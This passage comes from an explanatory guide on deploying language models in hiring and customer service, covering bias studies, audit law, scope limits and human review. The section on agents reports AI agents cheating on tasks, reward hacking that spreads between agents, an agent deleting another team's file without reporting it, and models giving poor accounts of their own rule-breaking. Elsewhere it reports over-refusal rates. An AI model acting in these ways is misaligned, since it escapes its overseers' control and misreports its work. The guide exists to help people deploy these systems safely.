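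Researchers first used paired applications to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarizes two American experiments. In the earlier one, applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In the later one, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the gap in callback rates was 1.6 percentage points.

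Gao and colleagues then ran a similar test on 14 language models. They invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US and told each model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women.

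| Model | Released | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 2.1 in favor of White names | 1.9 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | None clear | 5.8 in favor of women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.0 in favor of Black names | 0.8 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.0 in favor of Black names | 2.1 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | None clear | None clear |

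None of the models released since 2024 significantly favored White or male names. Gao and colleagues suspect that newer safety training reversed the older pattern, but they did not test this and had only one model from 2023. These gaps are also small enough for an employer to miss. Based on their figures, an employer would need about 1,000 pairs, not 215, for an 80% chance of detecting GPT-3.5 Turbo's race gap.

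A model with no average gap between groups may still treat individual applicants differently. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b accepted only the White-named applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 1,421. These counts nearly cancel out in the average, but the decisions differed in about 12% of pairs. Some of those differences were probably noise, and measuring how many would require repeated submissions under the same name.

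Other studies have found bias in the same direction with different résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, with each résumé shown under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used real résumés from information technology and reported gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favor of Black and female applicants.

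Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found nearly the opposite. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real jobs in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. When 18 models scored the résumés, those suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men did best and those suggesting Malay and Indian women did worst. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. On average, the best-treated group reached the top score for a job about 6 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group.

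The results may conflict partly because the signals differ. A model could reasonably treat a robotics club as evidence of skill, while a name carries little such information. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when Tan and colleagues changed only the languages listed, for jobs that required none of them, all four models tested chose the Chinese version most often. Safety training may also have reduced models' reliance on names but not on hobbies. The résumés were deliberately full of stereotypes, so real applications would probably produce smaller differences.

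The same model can get different results in different studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no sex gap and a race gap of 0.4 points in the test by Gao and colleagues, but it clearly favored women's names on the Japanese résumés. Karvonen and Marks found race gaps of 6 to 9 points in Gemini and two other commercial models when the prompt described a real company. An employer therefore cannot assume that its own tool will match a model's published bias results.

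Measured bias also depends on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), models from around 2023 rated women as more qualified and more hireable than otherwise identical men, but most of the models recommended paying women less. An employer that had tested a tool for bias in ranking candidates would have to test it again before using it to suggest salaries.

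### How New York City's audit law has worked

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports impact ratios by race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

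For a tool that scores applicants, the audit required by law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers often interview only those near the top. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. With equal numbers of men and women, about 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. At a cutoff that admits the top 10% of men, only about 7% of women qualify, and the ratio is 0.69. The published audit would therefore meet the four-fifths rule, but the employer's selection of interviewees would not.

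Missing data can also change the result. Suppose 300 men and 300 women state their sex, and the tool advances 90 of the men and 78 of the women, a ratio of 0.87. Another 400 applicants leave the question blank, and the tool advances 100 of them. If those 100 were 70 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the ratio for all applicants would be about 0.68. Gerchick and colleagues found that many published audits could conceal violations of the four-fifths rule in this way. The law also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

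Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Not all of that software falls under the law, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs does, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to follow a tool from year to year.

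In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

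The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). An employer in the city should expect more checks but should not treat a published audit as evidence that its tool is fair.

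### Removing names and other clues

The simplest remedy is to remove each applicant's name before the model reads the application. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did this, the advantage for women almost disappeared. That was nearly inevitable, because the two versions differed only in the name. The result shows that names had affected the models' output, but real applications may still reveal an applicant's gender in other ways after the name is removed.

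Removing names can also lead a model to refuse requests. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder tag had replaced the name. An employer could try a candidate number instead, and should count refusals separately for each format it tests.

Models can often infer an applicant's group from what remains. In the study by Tan and colleagues, models identified ethnicity and sex from languages and pastimes with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the languages as well as the other clues, one model's score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. To infer sex, that model relied mostly on activities, volunteering and hobbies.

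The employer can delete hobbies from every application and show languages only when the job requires them, but it has to keep education and work history, which also give clues to traits such as race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university alumni network to anonymous résumés, choosing either a historically Black university or a mostly White one of similar standing. When the prompt included a company description, the models favored the applicants linked to the historically Black universities.

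The employer should keep the names and any information on applicants' groups in a separate file, because it cannot compare the groups' selection rates without that information.

### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

An employer can tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. Early studies found that this worked, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed it using similarly simple prompts. They tried four instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, and the race gaps in four open-weight models stayed below 2 points.

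They then kept the instructions but added the name, location and published culture statement of a real company, such as Meta. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favor of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed the 6-to-9-point gaps mentioned earlier. Meta's statement included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing them made little difference.

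When Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer's real prompt is likely to include both a company description and a limit on how many candidates to accept, so a biased model could easily pass a test that uses a simpler prompt.

Instructions have not worked reliably on newer models either. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the five models they tested, including the 2026 model Claude Sonnet 4.6, to completely ignore the applicant's name and sex. The average advantage for women fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

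Asking a model to explain its decisions is no more dependable as a way to reduce bias. In the study by Tan and colleagues, it slightly increased the average differences between groups, though it helped some models. It also does little to expose bias. Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of that reasoning mentioned race or sex.

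### Scoring against job criteria

Having the model assess each job requirement separately helps an employer explain rejections and may also reduce bias, depending on how specific the requirements are. Hoffstedde and colleagues had the models give separate scores for four general criteria, which were relevance to the role, experience, cultural fit and overall quality. Women's names still got higher scores, including for cultural fit, where the difference was 0.14 points.

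Narrower questions leave less room for bias. A recruiter can check the answer to "Does the application list a current nursing license?" but not to "Would this person fit our culture?" The model can find the relevant line for each requirement, and ordinary software can then score the application using weights the employer chose. If a paired test still shows a difference, the employer can see which requirement caused it.

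This approach does not deal with a biased requirement. If the employer asks for five years of unbroken experience, the software will apply that rule consistently and still reject more people who have cared for children. The employer should have evidence that each requirement matters for the job.

### Changing the model or the cutoff

Since gaps differ so much between models, switching to another may be the easiest remedy for a company that rents one. The employer should compare the candidates using its own prompt, postings and past applications. It also has to check that the new model is at least as good at finding suitable applicants, because a model that scored everyone at random would show no bias but be useless.

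Lowering the cutoff for everyone can also bring the ratio of selection rates closer to 1. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, the ratio was 0.69 when the top 10% of men advanced. If the employer lowered the cutoff so that half the men advanced, about 42% of women would too, and the ratio would rise to 0.84. The scores would be no fairer, but fewer applicants would depend on small differences in them. Recruiters would have to read several times as many applications.

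### Editing the model's activations

The most consistent results so far come from changing the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks started with made-up texts about people of different races and sexes. At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* along which the model distinguishes them. They then adjusted every activation *v* as the model read a résumé:

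*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit sets this value to *b* for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit kept gaps typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the company descriptions and selective hiring under which the instructions had failed. It also reduced the bias caused by university affiliations, although the directions came from texts that stated race and sex much more openly. Scores on the MMLU benchmark fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models.

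The edit works only with a downloaded model, because the employer needs the weights. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open-weight models of 12 to 27 billion parameters, all much older than today's best, and their prompts had no detailed job descriptions. They compared only Black with White applicants and men with women. The edit probably would not remove a penalty for career gaps, because a model can penalize gaps without representing the applicant's sex.

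### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in group A and 25 in group B are qualified. The tool is equally accurate for both groups, advancing 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants advanced | 40 of 50 | 20 of 25 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 10 of 50 | 15 of 75 |
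| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Share of those advanced who are qualified | 80% | 57% |

The tool gives qualified applicants in both groups the same chance of advancing, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But the ratio of selection rates is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. A recruiter who interviews the people the tool advanced will also find that a smaller share of those from group B are qualified, and may start to distrust its recommendations for that group.

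To equalize the selection rates, the employer could advance 15 more people from group B, but only 5 of the group's remaining applicants are qualified. Qualified applicants, unqualified applicants, or both would then have a better chance of advancing in group B than in group A. Among the applicants advanced from group B, the share who are qualified would fall to 50% or less.

A better model would not resolve the conflict. A perfect tool would advance 50% of group A and 25% of group B, for a ratio of 0.50. For an imperfect tool, let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *s* the share of qualified applicants who advance and *f* the share of unqualified applicants who advance. The share of advanced applicants who are qualified is

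*qs* / [*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

A screening tool may advance the same share of qualified people in two groups, and the same share of unqualified people. If the groups differ in how many of their members are qualified, as a proportion of the group, then the share of advanced people who are qualified must also differ between them, unless the tool advances no unqualified people or no qualified people.

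The choice between these measures depends partly on how much the employer trusts its judgment of who is qualified. If that judgment comes from the ratings of past managers who undervalued group B, the true numbers of qualified applicants may be closer together than 50 and 25. Selection rates do not depend on such ratings, so they are useful for flagging a possible problem. To decide how to respond, the employer needs to find out what caused the gap. Ideally, experienced recruiters would assess a random sample of applications from both groups, including those the tool ranked low, without seeing names or scores.

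### Legal limits on correcting bias

Giving each group its own cutoff would equalize selection rates exactly, but it may be illegal. Since 1991, Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, has barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A ranking tool may well count as such a test. Removing names, dropping an unnecessary requirement or choosing a different model carries less legal risk, because the employer applies the same rule to everyone.

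The US government has moved further against disparate-impact claims since President Trump's 2025 order on disparate impact. Employers most often test for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate-impact claims under Title VII, including those guidelines, is unconstitutional. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the guidelines and was projected to take final action in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027.

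The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, who might relax their checks and then lose in court. State laws also still apply. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions.

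Even an employer concerned only with federal agencies still has reason to test after the change in policy. The EEOC now gives priority to disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone less favorably because of a protected trait (Arnall Golden Gregory, *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*). Title VII also protects men and White applicants, so a tool that scores women's names higher, as several recent models did, could lead to such a claim. Ogletree Deakins points out that statistics on group outcomes can serve as evidence of disparate treatment as well as disparate impact.

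American employers may also find it harder to get comparable data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers tell it the race and sex of their staff. New York City's law uses the categories from one of those reports, so the city might have to write its own categories.

The European Union has made it easier to use such data for testing. Its AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this to deployers and to other AI systems. It creates no duty for them to test, and they may use the data only where strictly necessary. They must also meet these conditions:

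- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people can see the data, and the employer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
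- The employer's records explain why it needed the data.

An employer in the EU should therefore begin with paired tests, which can use invented names and need no sensitive data. If it suspects a proxy that those tests cannot detect, it has a stronger case for comparing selection rates by ethnic origin. It should calculate those rates on its own systems, because sending applicants' ethnic origin to the model's vendor or an outside auditor could breach the condition on sharing data with other parties. Comparisons by sex or age fall under the ordinary data protection rules, because EU law does not treat either as sensitive data.

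## Keeping the system within its permitted use

Users can still ask for things outside a system's written scope. The insurer's scope statement excludes questions about whether the insurer will pay for a particular loss, but a customer whose ceiling is damaged will ask anyway. The insurer therefore has to enforce the exclusion through its software or its staff.

### From instructions to permissions

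The weakest limit is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "never say whether we will pay for a loss." It takes a minute to write, and the model can apply it to wordings nobody foresaw. But it only makes the forbidden reply less likely, because the model's output is partly random. In ordinary use, instructions tend to fail near the edge of the permitted use. The assistant may quote the burst-pipe clause correctly and then add "so you should be covered," which amounts to a coverage decision. Colleagues can also weaken an instruction by accident, such as by adding "always resolve the customer's question" to the same prompt.

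A screening classifier is a second model, usually a small one, that sorts each request as in or out of scope before the main model receives it. Blocking a request this way doesn't depend on the main model following its instructions. The classifier has trouble with messages that depend on earlier ones, such as "And the carpet?", and with messages that mix permitted and excluded questions, such as "How long do I have to report this, and will you cover it?" If it can only allow or block the whole message, it will be wrong about one of the two questions.

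The insurer can also restrict the model to fixed answer forms, which extend the earlier look-up method to whole replies. The model picks only a form and a clause, and ordinary software writes the reply. The assistant then cannot promise a payment, because none of the forms contains a promise. This limit fails when a question fits none of the forms. If a ceiling collapses under snow and the nearest form is for burst pipes, the customer may get the wrong clause and think the damage is covered. The forms need a "none of these" option that leads to a person, and the insurer should be concerned if the model rarely chooses it.

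Permissions restrict the data and tools that the system can use, whatever the model writes. The insurer can make the claim lookup read-only and have the software take the customer number from the login, so the assistant cannot fetch another customer's claim by mistake. If the employer gives the ranking tool no connection to staff records, nobody can casually use it to choose people for layoffs. Permissions usually fail because of what employees do. A developer may give the tool an account with broad access during testing and forget to restrict it, or a manager may export the staff files and upload them by hand. Permissions also do not control what the assistant tells people. An assistant with no access to the payment system can still tell a customer that a payment is on its way.

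The strongest limit is to hand the case to a person and take no action until that person does. The insurer's assistant transfers coverage questions to a claims handler, and the ranking tool sends nothing to applicants. A handover fails if nobody is available, for example when a customer reaches the queue at nine in the evening and gives up. It also fails if the person approves every case without checking it, and the company may not notice this for months.

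### What a screening filter blocks

Suppose the insurer's assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 3% are out of scope. The filter catches 95% of those but blocks 2% of the legitimate requests.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 300 out-of-scope requests | 285 | 15 |
| 9,700 legitimate requests | 194 | 9,506 |

The filter blocks 479 requests, of which 194 (41%) are legitimate. The share is high because legitimate requests outnumber the others by 32 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate blocks many of them. If only 1% of requests were out of scope, 68% of the blocked ones would be legitimate.

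Catching more out-of-scope requests would hardly change the share of blocked requests that are legitimate. Even if the filter caught 99% of out-of-scope requests, that share would still be about 40%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would lower it to 15%.

Switching the filter off because of the 41% alone could be an expensive mistake. In the earlier invented figures, each answer about payment lost the insurer an average of $68.60, and each answer about deadlines and paperwork gained $3.40. If all 300 out-of-scope requests are about payment, answering them would cost about $20,600. With the filter, the 15 misses cost about $1,030 and the 194 false alarms about $660. The insurer can make false alarms less annoying by sending blocked customers and their questions to staff instead of showing a refusal.

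The filter's misses are hard to measure from live traffic. Only 15 of the 9,521 requests that pass the filter are out of scope, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. The insurer can instead test the filter on past messages that its staff have marked as out of scope. If the filter catches 95 of 100, its true catch rate is plausibly between 89% and 98%.

### How reliably models decline off-topic requests

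Without a filter, the insurer depends on the main model to recognize what it should not answer. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (August 2026) tested a drug-design agent on ten out-of-scope requests, including one for a metal-organic framework, a type of porous material. The agent seldom recognized that the requested kind of molecule was out of scope, yet a judge model rated its replies as clear and relevant. Ten requests are too few for a reliable rate, but a company that grades only clarity and relevance would miss this kind of failure.

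*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test from about a year earlier. It turned each of 20 open-weight models into 21 different assistants, using system prompts that listed allowed and forbidden behavior. Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope, 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and versions of those unrelated questions reworded to resemble its own subject. The English results for five of the models were as follows.

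| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plainly off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for proper questions and the average of the two refusal rates. Mistral scores 80.0 and Qwen-3 scores 77.8. But the score gives proper and improper questions equal weight, and 97% of the insurer's questions are proper, so the insurer would probably prefer Qwen-3. At these rates, Mistral would refuse about 2,600 of the 9,700 proper questions, and Qwen-3 about 90.

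The low refusal rates in the last column come from deliberate attempts to mislead the model, which most customers do not make. But the insurer's most important exclusion also resembles its permitted subject. "Will you pay for my ceiling?" uses the same vocabulary as a permitted question about burst pipes, so a model that easily refuses a chemistry question may still answer this one. The insurer therefore has to test the model on the questions it should refuse.

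How well a model keeps to its permitted use also depends on the language of the question. Gemma refused 94% of plainly off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese, and Mistral accepted just 49% of on-topic questions in Hindi.

Better prompts can help. Lei and colleagues report that directing the model back to its system prompt improved refusals by 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 27% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Newer models may need less help, but the drug-design result is a reason to check whether they do.

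A refusal should also offer the customer a next step. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) recommends that an agent asked a question outside its task should admit its limits, ask for clarification or stop, and treats guessing in such cases as a form of hallucination.

### Agents that cheat on assigned tasks

An agent can also leave its scope while doing the job it was given. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope set for a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models called the behavior wrong less than half the time, so a deployer should not rely on an agent's own account of whether it kept to the rules.

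The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results for several more of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
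| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so a buyer should not give much weight to its lead over Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between either of them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

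These scenarios test for cheating, so the rates do not predict how often an insurance assistant would misbehave. User reports suggest that agents in everyday work more often do too much than try to fool a test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents and uses a language model to label them. The model labels 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's check without doing the task. It rates 40.7% of the incidents as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Nobody knows how many agent runs went well, so none of these figures is a failure rate.

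Restricting what an agent can do seems to help more than telling it to follow the rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 commercial and open-weight models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the working environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones, so an insurer that tests its agent on simple claims should not expect the same behavior on complicated ones.

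When a company uses several agents at once, having another AI reject bad work is not enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could read each other's submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If the insurer has a team of agents prepare claim summaries, it should remove rejected ones from the shared record so that other agents cannot copy them.

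### Why human reviewers miss errors

Companies often rely on a person to catch what the software lets through, and for some uses the law or the vendor's terms require a human reviewer. The main difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Reviewers may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to look for a problem because the machine did not flag one.

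The study closest to the ranking tool is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified but differed in apparent race. Without AI, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time.

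The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean rejecting a better one. Professional recruiters might resist a plainly bad recommendation more often. But many applicants for real jobs are about equally good, and a recruiter's review would do little to correct a biased ranking of them. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

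Experience helps people resist automation bias but is not enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
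| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. On those cases, the reviewers protected the hospital much less than one would expect from their usual accuracy.

A better model can make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed résumés with AI advice of differing quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. If the insurer moves to a model that makes fewer errors, its claims handlers could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

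Rarity has a similar effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target among other objects in a series of images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading policy answers is a different task, but the assistant's errors are also rare. In the earlier example, the insurer needed a reviewer who caught about 87% of errors to break even, and a reviewer who missed 30% would catch only 70%.

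### Invented references at Deloitte and in court

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the final installment of its fee for a government report that had cost about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that Australia uses to penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

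Anyone could have found the error by looking up the references, but neither the firm nor the department checked them before publication. Consultancies still do not seem to have solved the problem. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, Hale (2026) reported in June that a KPMG publication about AI was full of hallucinations.

Lawyers have made the same mistake in public since 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that they first stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. They would have discovered the problem if they had looked for the opinions in the courts' own records instead of relying on copies from the same model, which could not verify that the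 cases were real.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 in May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), so most are not failures of professional review.

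The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of this year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth quarter with about five weeks left. According to Robert, Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline and thinks the total is small, all things considered. But the database includes only cases in which a court noticed a problem and wrote about it. Nobody knows how many false statements courts missed, or how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

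The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Hicks notes that they range from fake cases to arguments that harm the client in less obvious ways. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the plaintiffs' lawyer revised a brief with AI and did not check the citations. After the other side complained, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyer led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff, so Brinsa presents the case as a failure to do the basic work of reading the decisions.

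### Designs that help reviewers

Reviewers do better if they make their own decision before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, using 199 participants. Together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a company that picks the review screen its staff prefer may get the least effective one.

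For the ranking tool, a recruiter would read an application and record "interview" or "do not interview" before the score appears. Doing this for all 400 applications would take most of the time the tool saves. The employer could instead do it for a random 40, including some the tool ranked low. This would also give the employer some evidence about applicants it would otherwise never meet.

Seeded errors are mistakes that the company plants to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The insurer could add drafts to the claims handlers' queue that give a wrong deadline or omit an exclusion, and have the software block those drafts from reaching customers. Seeding should also keep reviewers more alert, because they see errors more often.

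The insurer would need to seed a fair number of errors to learn much. If handlers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is plausibly between 66% and 90%, so it could be above or below the 87% needed to break even. If they catch 160 out of 200, the range is about 74% to 85%, and the insurer can conclude that they fall short. The seeded errors also have to resemble the assistant's real ones, because handlers who learn to spot obvious fakes could score well in the test and still miss an outdated clause.

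Showing the source passage beside each claim makes the claim easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to verify. A claims handler who sees "you have 60 days" next to a clause that says 30 can correct the error in seconds. The screen should also show the date of the wording and the customer's policy number, so the handler can check whether the clause is outdated.

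The company also has to limit how much each person reviews. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and found that they missed more after the first half hour. A recruiter who has four hours to review 400 applications can spend 36 seconds on each. At three minutes each, the work would take 20 hours. If the company cannot pay for 20 hours, it should have the recruiter review fewer applications properly and find another safeguard for the rest, instead of recording that a person reviewed all 400.

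### Whether review is worth its cost

Human judgment can improve on the machine's. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI alone did, and more deliberation made the results fairer. People may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a two-year gap in an application was parental leave. When a check is quick and has a clear answer, like looking up a court case, the effort is very small compared with the harm it prevents.

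Critics argue that human review often protects the company more than the people affected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer who takes the blame for a system they hardly control a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable while shifting responsibility away from agencies and vendors. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that the planned oversight works.

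Blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. The Delaware lawyer signed the brief and had two chances to open the cited decisions, and the court ordered him, rather than his firm, to pay $2,500. But if a recruiter who has 36 seconds per application and no authority to change the ranking passes over a good applicant, the employer that set up the work is responsible.

Green's demand for evidence is reasonable for businesses too, and the insurer can provide much of that evidence from its own records. If 3% of the assistant's drafts are wrong and claims handlers catch 87% of the errors, they should correct about 26 of every 1,000 drafts. If they correct only two, either the assistant has become much better or the handlers have stopped reading the drafts. The insurer can find out which by planting errors in some drafts and checking whether the handlers catch them. Until it knows, it should not use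 the review to justify letting the assistant answer riskier questions.

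## Checking that the tested model is still the one running

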